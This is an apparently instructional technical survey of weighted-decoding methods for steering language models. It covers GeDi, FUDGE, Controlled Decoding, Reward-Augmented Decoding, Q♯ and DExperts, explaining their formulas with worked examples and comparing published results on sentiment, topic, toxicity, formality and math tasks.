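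Other measurements rank the methods in the same order but differ on the size of the gaps. In *LM-Steer*, Han, Xu and colleagues found that GeDi took 2.94 times as long as the base model and PPLM took 270 times as long. A guide as large as its base model would produce a ratio near 3. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran each system with its developers' settings. When steering sentiment, GeDi took 2.8 seconds per text and PPLM took 37.4, even though PPLM was steering a much smaller GPT-2. For topics, the gap was smaller, with GeDi taking 3.2 seconds and PPLM 11.7.

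Scoring all tokens together restricts what the scores can be. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) analyses this restriction for reward models that score the vocabulary in one pass, a design it traces partly to GeDi. The scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. In the linear version of the design, the model computes each row from a single list of d numbers, so the table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) is at most d. For a model of GPT-2's size, d is around a thousand and the table has 50,257 columns, so the model cannot adjust every token's score freely in every context. A classifier that reads each candidate separately avoids this limit but needs thousands of runs.

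### Why a strength of 30 is less extreme than it looks

The simple formula breaks down on long texts. If each of the first 100 tokens is 10 percent more likely under the positive label than under the negative one, the text's probabilities under the two labels differ by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A neutral next word then gets a score of 0.9999, and a word that is 19 times more likely under the negative label still gets 0.9986. Because all the scores are so close to 1, the guide hardly steers the output.

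Krause and colleagues therefore normalise by length:

p(c | x₁…xₜ) = p(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) / Σ p(c′) · P(x₁…xₜ | c′)^(α/t)

The sum runs over the two labels, t is the number of tokens so far, p(c) is the assumed share of texts with label c, and α is a scale the guide learns in training. Raising a probability to the power 1/t replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. With α = 1 and equally common labels, the neutral word now scores 0.524 and the negative one 0.516.

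That gap is small, and the steering strength ω magnifies it. GeDi draws from a weighted version of Bayes' rule,

p_w(x | prefix, c) ∝ p(x | prefix) · p(c | prefix + x)^ω

with ω = 30, where the exact rule has ω = 1. The negative word's probability relative to the neutral one falls by about a third. Without the length normalisation, the same exponent would have lowered it by only 4 percent.

Early in a text, normalisation has the opposite effect and weakens the exponent. If ω = 30 were applied to the scores in the table above, "wonderfully" would take practically all the probability. But if the same three candidates came up as the twentieth token, after nineteen that were equally likely under both labels, their scores would be 0.49, 0.50 and 0.54. The weighted probabilities would then be 0.73 for "100", 0.09 for "a" and 0.18 for "wonderfully". An exponent of 30 on normalised scores can therefore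 have less effect than its size suggests, although the learned value of α also matters. When the exponent does overpower the base model, the text becomes less fluent. *Air-Decoding* (2023) calls this loss of fluency at high control strength "Attribute Collapse".

GeDi also filters the tokens, which can be much harsher than the weighting. It ranks tokens by attribute score, unlike nucleus sampling, and keeps them from the top down until they hold at least a share ρ = 0.2 of the weighted probability. It also keeps any other token that scores above τ = 0.8 and removes the rest.

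In the example, the program keeps "wonderfully" (0.18) and then "a", which brings the total to 0.27, and stops. It discards "100", the right answer and by far the most likely token, because its attribute score is slightly below neutral. "Wonderfully" ends up with a probability of 0.68. The numbers are made up, and a real vocabulary has many more positive or neutral words, but the rule doesn't protect a token that the base model strongly prefers. The filter can discard up to 80 percent of the probability.

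None of this follows from Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein credit GeDi with strong performance but remark that it "relies on several heuristics".

### Training the guide to tell the labels apart

A class-conditional model normally learns by predicting each token of a labelled text from the label and the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens with the true label c, this generative loss is

L_g = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c)

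It gives the guide usable probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which GeDi needs. But most words in a review have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so a model can reach a low loss by predicting grammar and common phrases well while almost ignoring the label. The two columns of the table would then be nearly identical, and every score would be close to 0.5.

Krause and colleagues add a discriminative loss, which penalises the guide when Bayes' rule gives the wrong label for a training text:

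L_d = −log p(c | x₁…x_T)

Computing it means running every text through the guide under both labels. The loss falls only when the true label makes the text more probable relative to the other label, so it pushes the guide to use the label. On its own it would be a poor teacher of language, since two absurdly small probabilities give a perfect score as long as their ratio is right. The full loss mixes the two:

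L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

For sentiment, Krause and colleagues compared λ = 0.6 with λ = 1.0, which is ordinary generative training.

Both losses apply to whole training texts, though GeDi uses the guide on unfinished ones. The generative loss helps with this because it trains a prediction at every position. But the score measures how well the words so far fit the label, not how well the finished text is likely to fit it.

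### Book openings and a guide that knew only film reviews

One of GeDi's experiments comes close to directly testing whether a guide replaces its base model. Krause and colleagues trained the guide on film reviews labelled positive or negative, then used openings from books as prompts. Film reviews and novels differ in vocabulary, tense and narrator, among other things. If the guide determined the content, the prompts should have produced film reviews instead of stories.

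The comparison covered 13 systems, including plain GPT-2 XL, PPLM, CTRL, GeDi with guides trained at both values of λ, and the guide generating text by itself. Human raters judged the texts for tone, fluency, and how much they resembled a book.

The guide turned the book openings into reviews when it wrote by itself. Attached to GPT-2 XL, it changed the tone, but the text still read mostly like a book. The guide's weights and training data were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the program used the guide's probabilities directly or used only the ratio of its probabilities under the two labels.

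GeDi's score depends on the ratio between the guide's probabilities for a word under the two labels. Suppose that in the middle of a story, GPT-2 XL gives "film" a probability of 0.00001, while the guide gives it 0.004 under each label. Used alone, the guide would produce "film" 400 times as often as GPT-2 XL would. In GeDi's formula, 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.004) is 0.5, the neutral score, so "film" gains nothing over other neutral words and remains as rare as GPT-2 XL made it.

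More generally, suppose that the guide's probability for a token is the product of two factors: d(x), which reflects what all film reviews have in common, and s(x, c), which depends on the label. Then

P(x | c) / P(x | c̄) = [d(x) · s(x, c)] / [d(x) · s(x, c̄)] = s(x, c) / s(x, c̄)

The factor shared by both labels cancels, however large it is. It may include the small model's errors as well as its subject matter. If the model produces poor grammar but makes the same mistakes under both labels, those mistakes cancel. A small model that generates poor text can therefore still be a useful guide, and methods that subtract one small language model's logits from another's rely on the same effect.

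Only what the labels share equally cancels out. "Masterpiece" is common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones, so it gets a high score, even though the word is seldom useful in a cheerful novel. Positive and negative reviews may also differ in ways unrelated to praise, for instance if angry people write about different kinds of film. All such differences affect how positive the guide rates a word. A strength above 1 also enlarges small imbalances. At the first token, where length normalisation with α = 1 has no effect, a word that is 10 percent likelier under the wanted label can become four times as likely relative to a neutral one.

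This seems to happen in one of the published samples, where a story steered toward negativity drifts into a review. The contrast had not fully cancelled the style of the reviews used in training. Once a few review-like words appear, GPT-2 XL itself will tend to continue in that style, so guidance could start the drift and the base model could complete it.

The experiment is good evidence that a guide can change the tone of a text without bringing in the whole domain it was trained on. Like PPLM's tests, it used open-ended prompts and did not check facts or reasoning. GPT-2 XL also had little factual knowledge or reasoning ability that a guide could damage. The experiment could not show whether a plot holds together over a chapter, because GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time.

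### Topics it had never seen, and toxic text

Sentiment needs only two labels, but there are usually more than two topics. Krause and colleagues turned topic control into a yes-or-no question by putting "true" or "false" before the topic's name. In training, a sports article follows "true sports" in one example and "false business" in another. During generation, the guide runs on the text so far twice, once after "true sports" and once after "false sports", however many topics there are.

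The training set had only four topics: world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The topic is an ordinary word in the guide's input, so a user can replace it with another. Krause and colleagues found that GeDi could steer toward topics it had never trained on from a single keyword. The guide began as a pretrained language model, so it already had some knowledge of which words go with "space" or "climate", and training on the four topics had taught it how to use a keyword.

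*Attribute Alignment* (2021), which presents a competing method, reports that GeDi frequently produced "Palestinian" when given the topic "world". The word separates world news from the other three categories in a news collection, but it is hardly what a person means by the topic. This is the same leak as "masterpiece" in a novel. GeDi learns what distinguishes the labels in its training data, which may not match the attribute the user wants.

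To reduce toxicity, the guide learned to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text and then steered GPT-2 XL toward the non-toxic label. Krause and colleagues report significantly less toxic output with no loss of linguistic quality, though the quality rating does not show whether the replies stayed as informative. Cancelling the features that toxic and non-toxic text share should help here too, since the guide can learn from internet comments without making the base model write like an internet commenter.

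### How GeDi fared in other hands

Lorandi and Belz tested GeDi against other systems on the same 7,231 prompts, using three random seeds and scoring the texts with three classifiers. On average, 91.2 percent of GeDi's texts were classified as having the intended sentiment, which put it third of nine systems and within 1.5 points of the best. It almost always succeeded when the target was negative, but was less reliable when the target was positive. On topics it came second of seven with 84.0 percent, behind a system that scored 84.3. A prompted Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, an instruction-following model from 2023, nearly matched GeDi on sentiment at 90.7 percent but reached only 55.6 on topics.

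The averages somewhat overstate GeDi's performance. Two of the three sentiment classifiers used as judges were trained on sentences from film reviews, much like GeDi's guide, and scored it at 95.0 and 97.6 percent. The third was trained on Yelp reviews of businesses and scored it at 81.0 percent. That classifier tends to miss positive texts, which may explain some of the gap, but it scored the leading system at 92.3 percent, close to that system's scores from the other two classifiers. All three topic classifiers were trained on the news collection that supplied GeDi's four topics, so they may well give high scores for the same telltale words that GeDi promotes.

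GeDi's control reduced fluency. Lorandi and Belz measured fluency by the probability that two language models assign to a text, adjusted for rare words, and GeDi ranked seventh of nine on sentiment and sixth of seven on topics. One of those two models was GPT-2 XL, which is also the model GeDi steers, so GeDi may have been pushing the text toward wording to which GPT-2 XL assigns low probability. Without a score for unsteered GPT-2 XL, the size of the effect is unclear. GeDi's texts also had the most varied word pairs in both tests. *Attribute Alignment* had reported the opposite, with GeDi more than ten points behind its own method on variety and prone to repeating phrases. Decoding settings, such as a penalty on repeated words, could easily reverse such a result.

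GeDi did far worse on newer base models in An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, which compared it with SWAI, their own method of boosting tokens according to word counts. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and GPT-4o judged the texts. These are the results for the larger model:

| Attribute | Prompt only (% correct) | GeDi (% correct) | Prompt only, perplexity | GeDi, perplexity |
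|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (3 classes) | 37.1 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Politeness (3 classes) | 56.7 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 52.0 |

Random guessing would get a third of these right. GeDi did barely better than that on reading level and much worse on politeness, where it also nearly tripled the perplexity. In a separate toxicity test, GeDi reached 52.6 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for prompting.

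A score below chance suggests a problem with the guide or its settings, and An and colleagues had more reason to tune SWAI than its rivals. The attributes also suit GeDi poorly. Each has a middle class, such as neutral politeness, with no natural opposite, and difficult texts differ from easy ones in sentence structure as well as word choice. In the original experiments, the two labels were true opposites and the training data suited the attribute. The quality of GeDi's scores depends on that contrast, and a base model with several times as many parameters did not make up for a poor contrast.

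## How does FUDGE judge a text that is not yet finished?

The attribute model in FUDGE ("Future Discriminators for Generation") estimates the probability that the text will have the attribute once it is finished, whereas GeDi's score measures how well the words so far fit a label. Yang and Klein consider predicting the finished text's attribute the main difference between FUDGE and earlier forms of weighted decoding.

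### The attribute now and the attribute at the end

One test of FUDGE was completing rhyming couplets. In one example, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and FUDGE had reached the seventh with "for this shall be the end. That's". "Clear" rhymes, but it would come two syllables too early, so FUDGE chose "pretty" and then "clear". FUDGE's classifier estimates whether the finished line will rhyme, and it gives "pretty" a high score because "clear" can then follow in the right place. A classifier that checked only the text so far for a rhyme would give "pretty" no credit.

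Looking ahead also helps with topics. PPLM's word list raises the probability that the next token is a listed word. When FUDGE steered toward space, its output included "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but "Earth" was, and a text about a mysterious ship can easily go on to mention it.

In the boiling-point example, "100" had an attribute score of 0.40. In FUDGE, this should mean that if the base model finished the reply many times after "100", 40 percent of the replies would be positive. FUDGE applies the token-by-token form of Bayes' rule to such scores in three steps:

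1. The base model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the program keeps the 200 likeliest.
2. The program appends each of these tokens to the prefix, and the attribute model scores the 200 results.
3. The program multiplies each token's probability by its score, rescales the products to sum to 1 and draws a token.

No token outside the 200 candidates can appear, however high its score would be. In the topic tests, the success score was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so a larger pool would have added little. FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, not gradients, and the same attribute model works with any base model that uses the same tokens. FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

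Yang and Klein train the attribute model on every prefix of each labelled text. A formal sentence of 12 tokens becomes 12 examples, all labelled "formal", even if the first is just "I". Many informal sentences also begin with "I", so the training data contain this prefix with both labels. The model reaches the lowest loss by outputting the share of sentences beginning with "I" that are formal, which estimates the probability that a sentence with this beginning will be formal.

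To combine several attributes, FUDGE adds the logarithms of their scores to the base model's logits, which is equivalent to multiplying the scores. This is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Suppose half of the possible continuations are polite, and the same half are formal. The probability that a continuation is both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. Counting the same property twice squares its score, which makes the steering stronger than it should be under Bayes' rule. If the polite continuations are exactly the informal ones, the product is again 0.25, although no continuation is both polite and formal.

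One could easily raise the score to a power on purpose, but Yang and Klein choose not to because the result would no longer be p(x|a). In the boiling-point example, raising the score to the fifth power would make "wonderfully" the most likely token at 57 percent and leave "100" at 34 percent.

### Couplets, topics and translations

The couplet test gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to add a second line that rhymed with it, was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), and ended a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three properties. Yang and Klein trained a separate small network for each property on 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium. These texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so FUDGE had to combine properties it had learned separately.

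| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium alone | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Grammaticality is the average probability that a line is grammatical, as estimated by another classifier. FUDGE lost as much grammaticality as fine-tuning did and had a higher perplexity, but it succeeded twice as often. Some loss is unavoidable, because the base model rarely writes lines that meet all three conditions. PPLM probably failed because its attribute models use GPT-2's final-layer activations, from which metre and rhyme seem hard to extract, whereas FUDGE's networks use the text itself. Shakespeare's score reflects the checker more than the verse, because the checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.

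The topic test repeated PPLM's set-up of seven word lists and 20 openings. FUDGE's attribute model takes a prefix and a word and estimates the probability that the word will appear later in the text. A text about space does not need every space word, so the program adds up the log-probabilities for all N words on the list and multiplies the sum by λ/N, with λ = 4, which is roughly like requiring four of the words. Success was measured by how many different words from a second list of related words, not used for steering, appeared in each text on average. FUDGE scored 0.59, PPLM 0.48, the fine-tuned model 0.28 and plain GPT-2 0.22. In side-by-side comparisons, human raters found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45 percent of PPLM's, and rated the two about equally fluent, at 4.16 and 4.05.

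λ acts as a steering strength, which FUDGE otherwise avoids using. Raising λ from 2 to 8 increased success from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

The third test is the most informative about replacement because it can show whether the translation keeps the original meaning. The base model translated transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE steered it toward formal English. Yang and Klein scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human references, and used a separate classifier to estimate formality. The references were fluent rewritten translations. They also compared FUDGE with a pipeline in which a second language model rewrote the finished translation in a formal style.

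| Method | BLEU | Formality | BLEU, translator tuned on similar conversations | Formality, tuned translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |
| Translator, then rewriting | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |

The rewriting model produced almost perfectly formal English but lost much of the meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning but raised formality by only 0.06 or 0.07. Many of its changes were to punctuation and capital letters. A more substantial change removed a false start, turning "Ah, in my, in England, for example" into "Ah, in England, for example". Such tidying may raise the BLEU score, since the references were tidy too. The test shows that the base model can still determine the content when the guide has the strength given by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show what would happen if the guide raised formality to 0.9.

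### What the score has to be

The correct score for a prefix is an average over everything the base model might write next:

P(a | prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) · p(a | prefix + continuation)

The sum runs over all possible continuations. With this score, the finished texts follow p(x|a), except for a slight error from considering only 200 candidates.

To predict how the base model will finish a text, FUDGE's attribute model has to learn from texts that the base model wrote. In the couplet and topic tests, the attribute models did learn from texts by GPT-2, the base model. The formality model learned from human sentences instead. Its score for "I want" was therefore the share of formal sentences among those that people had begun with these words, and the translation model that FUDGE steers may finish such sentences differently.

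Small errors in the attribute model can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a base model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where the desired attribute is that no c appears. Exact sampling would give equal numbers of a's and b's on average. If the attribute model overrates every prefix ending in "a" by 10 percent, FUDGE's rule picks "a" 52.4 percent of the time. Nobody would notice this in a text of 100 letters. But a text of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 a's, and exact sampling would hardly ever give more than 5,150. All the texts would still have the attribute, so attribute accuracy would not reveal the error.

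In another of their examples, the score is correct but lags one token behind, so all candidates for the next token get the same score and the guide has no effect.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose backtracking as a remedy. At each step, the program may remove the last token, with a probability that depends on the current prefix's score, or add one by FUDGE's rule. If an exact check of finished texts is available, the output approaches the target distribution even when the scores for unfinished texts are off by a constant factor. Generation takes longer because the number of steps grows at least with the square of the text's length. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for Python code, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 but did not improve the mix of data types.

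*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the base model's continuations with those of a much simpler model. This is a hidden Markov model, trained to imitate the base model, in which a limited set of hidden states determines which words are likely. A program can compute the sum over all of its continuations exactly, provided the classifier is a product of one weight per token. The method, TRACE, adds about 10 percent to the generation time. It reduced toxicity more than GeDi and FUDGE did, and it needs about three seconds of training for a new attribute. But the classifier ignores word order, so it cannot recognise that "not bad" is praise.

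### From attributes to rewards

Helpfulness and many other qualities are matters of degree, so developers often measure them with a reward model, which gives a finished text x a score r(x). Maximising the reward alone would lead to text that the base model would never write. The usual aim is therefore to find the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q is the average over texts drawn from q, p is the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. To find the best q, define

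p\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Writing out the KL divergence between q and p\* and rearranging gives

E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p\*)

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p\*. The best distribution is therefore p\*, and 1/β acts as the steering strength. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory from 2007, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

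To generate one token at a time, one adds up p\* over all texts that begin with the prefix and a given next token:

p\*(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · E[exp(r/β) | prefix + token]

For each token, the program adds log E[exp(r/β)] to the logit, where the average E is again over the base model's own continuations. FUDGE is the case r/β = log p(a|x). The exponential then cancels the logarithm, leaving the average of p(a|x) over all continuations, which is P(a | prefix and token).

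This also explains why an exponent on FUDGE's score has no basis in the whole-text formula. With the reward log p(a|x) and β = 1/ω, the exact rule averages p(a|x)^ω over continuations. If every finished text either has the attribute or lacks it, p(a|x) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Raising the average to the power ω does change the result, because it favours tokens after which success is nearly certain over tokens after which it is only likely.

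### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the link between FUDGE and rewards explicit in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They guide decoding with a value function V, which estimates the average reward of the finished text if the base model writes the rest. The program multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/β).

Mudgal and colleagues train V in two ways. In the first, which they call CD-FUDGE, the base model writes full replies, the reward model scores each one, and V learns to predict that score from every prefix. They prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the same solution as training on the true averages. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later. It trains V's prediction for each prefix to match that average and uses the actual reward only at the end of the reply. CD-Q can learn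 from replies that the base model did not write, as long as the base model supplies the next-token probabilities.

Labelling every prefix with the final reward makes the labels noisy, because a text with a good opening can still end badly. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) raises this objection and proposes training only the combined predictions for a text to match its reward. The noise averages out with enough texts from the base model, so it mainly increases the amount of training data needed.

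The value function V averages the reward itself, while the exact formula averages exp(r/β). *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.1, and another leads to a reward of 1 in 5 percent of continuations and 0 in the rest. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so Controlled Decoding favours the first token. That would be right only if the guide switched off after one token, but the guide stays active and can steer the text toward the rare good continuation. With β = 0.1, the exact rule multiplies the first token's probability by about 2.7 and the second's by about 1,100.

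Most of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments used Google's PaLM 2-XXS as both base model and guide, so the guide was not small compared with the model it steered. They also tested blockwise control, in which the base model writes several alternative blocks of up to 32 tokens and the program keeps the one to which the guide assigns the highest value. For longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. For helpful and harmless replies, token-by-token steering hardly improved on the other methods. Blockwise control gave a clear gain there but still fell short of picking the best complete reply. The value functions agreed with human preferences in about 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model, so they had lost part of the reward model's signal.

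In blockwise control, the base model writes every word and the guide only chooses among passages that the base model was likely to produce, so the guide can add less content of its own. When Mudgal and colleagues attached their guide to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, the guide worked about as well as picking the best complete reply. They kept the KL divergence below 10 because the steered model tends to overfit the reward above that.

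### A reward model the size of GPT-2 Small

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a guide that is small in absolute terms. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. As in FUDGE, every prefix has the label of the whole text, but the loss weights each prefix by its position, so in a 20-token comment the last prefix counts 20 times as much as the first. During generation, the program takes the base model's k likeliest tokens and computes

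softmax(z + ρ/β)

where z are their logits and ρ the rewards of the prefix with each token added. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the guide can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β). FUDGE has no such limit, and a score near 0 practically rules a token out.

The reward model reads text from left to right and keeps its earlier activations, so it processes only one new token per candidate. Steered generation still took 3.4 times as much computation as unsteered generation with GPT-2 Large as the base model, but only 3 percent more with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

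On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Reward-Augmented Decoding produced the least toxic continuations of the methods tested, including several that retrain the base model. It also balanced toxicity and perplexity better than PPLM and GeDi, though Deng and Raffel did not include FUDGE in the comparison. The reward model also reduced toxicity in the LLaMA models, with little loss of fluency or variety. But the continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and no one checked their content. The reward model was trained on comments written by people, so its scores are not averages over LLaMA's own continuations.

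### Guides for models with 70 billion parameters

Zhou and colleagues tested guides on math problems with right or wrong answers, using school arithmetic from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH. Their method, Q♯, learns the distribution of rewards instead of the average and uses that distribution to compute E[exp(r/β)]. In a second round of training, the base model completes prefixes that were written under guidance, so that the guide learns from the kind of text it will later score. The guide was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

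| Base model and test | Alone (% correct) | Controlled Decoding (% correct) | Q♯ (% correct) | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than Controlled Decoding, but it stayed much closer to the base model. The way the two methods weight tokens may be why. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.1, Q♯ weights each token by 1 + 22,025 · P(correct), which is almost proportional to the probability of a correct answer, so it is practically the same as FUDGE. If a token raises the chance of a correct answer from 25 to 50 percent, Q♯ doubles its relative probability, while Controlled Decoding with the same β multiplies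 it by 12.

The same small guide raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1. With 500 test problems, the first gain is only about a dozen more correct answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, accuracy rose by about one point, but the most common of eight answers was correct slightly less often. A guide with one seventieth of the base model's parameters is unlikely to have supplied the solutions itself. In these tests it seems to have helped the base model use skill it already had, since guided solutions usually began like the unguided ones and then avoided a mistake.

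In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) applied FUDGE to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to make its Japanese easier for beginners. The attribute model, a small ModernBERT, estimates a sentence's difficulty from its first words. Six students judged the replies, and the share they could understand rose from 39.4 percent with a simple prompt to 83.3 percent with FUDGE.

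Unlike Yang and Klein, Jin and colleagues use a strength factor, multiplying the attribute model's scores by 0.8 and the base model's logits by 0.2 before adding them. Besides strengthening the attribute model's influence, this raises the base model's probabilities to the power 0.2, so a token that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely. The text stayed fluent, and Jin and colleagues suspect this was because the program considered only the base model's 50 most likely tokens. When the attribute model's weight exceeded 0.9, fluency fell sharply. The study measured whether learners understood the replies, and simple small talk has little factual content to lose.

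Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) use the value function as a cut-off in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They remove tokens after which a safe reply is too unlikely and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses an explicit value function, trained with the CD-FUDGE loss, to choose among blocks of text, and an implicit one to adjust the token probabilities within each block. The implicit function compares a small language model before and after training on human preferences, scoring each token by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. When GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters steered larger GPT-2 models, the explicit function was better at choosing blocks. For single tokens, the implicit function clearly improved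 sentiment control, while the explicit one had hardly any effect.

Rohatgi and colleagues attribute this to each language model's next-token probabilities summing to 1. The ratio of two models' probabilities is therefore always the exact value function for some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. As a result, its errors do not build up along the text as a separately trained value function's can.

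In a test of general instruction following, integrated guidance raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5 to 26.5 percent, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's from 25.6 to 33.8 percent. The models behind the implicit guide had 7 billion parameters each, as many as Mistral, so some of the gain may come from the guide's own abilities.

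## Can the difference between two small language models steer a large one?

Two small language models can steer a large one if they differ mainly in the attribute the user wants. One is trained on texts that have the attribute and the other on texts that lack it. A token that the first model rates higher than the second therefore probably moves the text toward the attribute. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) calls the first model the expert and the second the anti-expert, and adds the difference between their logits directly to the large model's logits. GeDi makes the same comparison but converts it into an attribute score.

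### A ratio with no upper limit

All three models read the prefix, and the program draws the next token from

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

where z are the base model's logits, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α is the steering strength. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this is the same as

p̃(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · [p⁺(token | prefix) / p⁻(token | prefix)]^α

Whatever the two small models have in common cancels out, as in GeDi, so Liu, Sap and colleagues trained the non-toxic expert on comments from the same collection as the toxic comments.

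The two methods differ in how much they can raise a token's probability. Let r = p⁺/p⁻. If the prefix is equally likely under both labels, GeDi's score is r/(1 + r), which never exceeds 1. A neutral token (r = 1) scores 0.5, so at a strength of 1, GeDi can at most double a token's probability relative to a neutral one.

| Ratio r | GeDi score | GeDi's effect relative to a neutral token | DExperts' effect relative to a neutral token |
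|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 0.05 | × 0.1 | × 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 19 | 0.95 | × 1.9 | × 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | × 2 | × 1,000 |

DExperts and GeDi can both suppress a token almost completely, but only DExperts can boost one without limit. GeDi's limit is loose because an exponent ω raises it to 2^ω, which is about a billion at the usual setting of 30. In practice, length normalisation restrains GeDi more than this limit does.

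In the boiling-point example, the small model's ratios are 0.67 for "100", 1 for "a" and 19 for "wonderfully". GeDi's formula at a strength of 1 leaves "100" with a probability of 0.86. DExperts with α = 1 gives "100" a probability of 0.57, "a" 0.08 and "wonderfully" 0.36. With α = 2, the probability of "wonderfully" rises to 0.94.

DExperts therefore cuts the base model's distribution down to its nucleus of most likely tokens before it applies the ratio, so the small models can only reweight those tokens. With a threshold of 0.95, this removes "wonderfully", and "100" keeps a probability of 0.83 even at α = 2. GeDi's filter, by contrast, can discard the base model's most likely token. The drawback is that DExperts cannot produce a wanted word outside the nucleus at any steering strength.

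### Less toxic text and more positive text

For the toxicity test, Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments, then used these models to steer GPT-2 Large with α = 2. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated them. For sentiment, they tuned the small models on positive and negative film reviews, fewer than 5,000 of each, and set α to 3.2. Some sentiment prompts were neutral, and others were so negative that all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations were negative.

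| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity, toxicity | Positive texts, neutral prompts (%) | Positive texts, negative prompts (%) | Perplexity, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| Expert alone | 46.4 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| DExperts, 774-million guides | 12.8 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
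| DExperts, 124-million guides | 11.8 | 38.2 | 94.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 |

DExperts beat PPLM and GeDi on every measure in the table except perplexity in the toxicity test. There, PPLM's perplexity was close to that of DExperts with the larger guides and lower than that of DExperts with the smaller ones. PPLM was so slow that it ran on only a tenth of the prompts. GeDi ran with its developers' recommended settings, and retraining its sentiment guide on the reviews used for DExperts made its results slightly worse.

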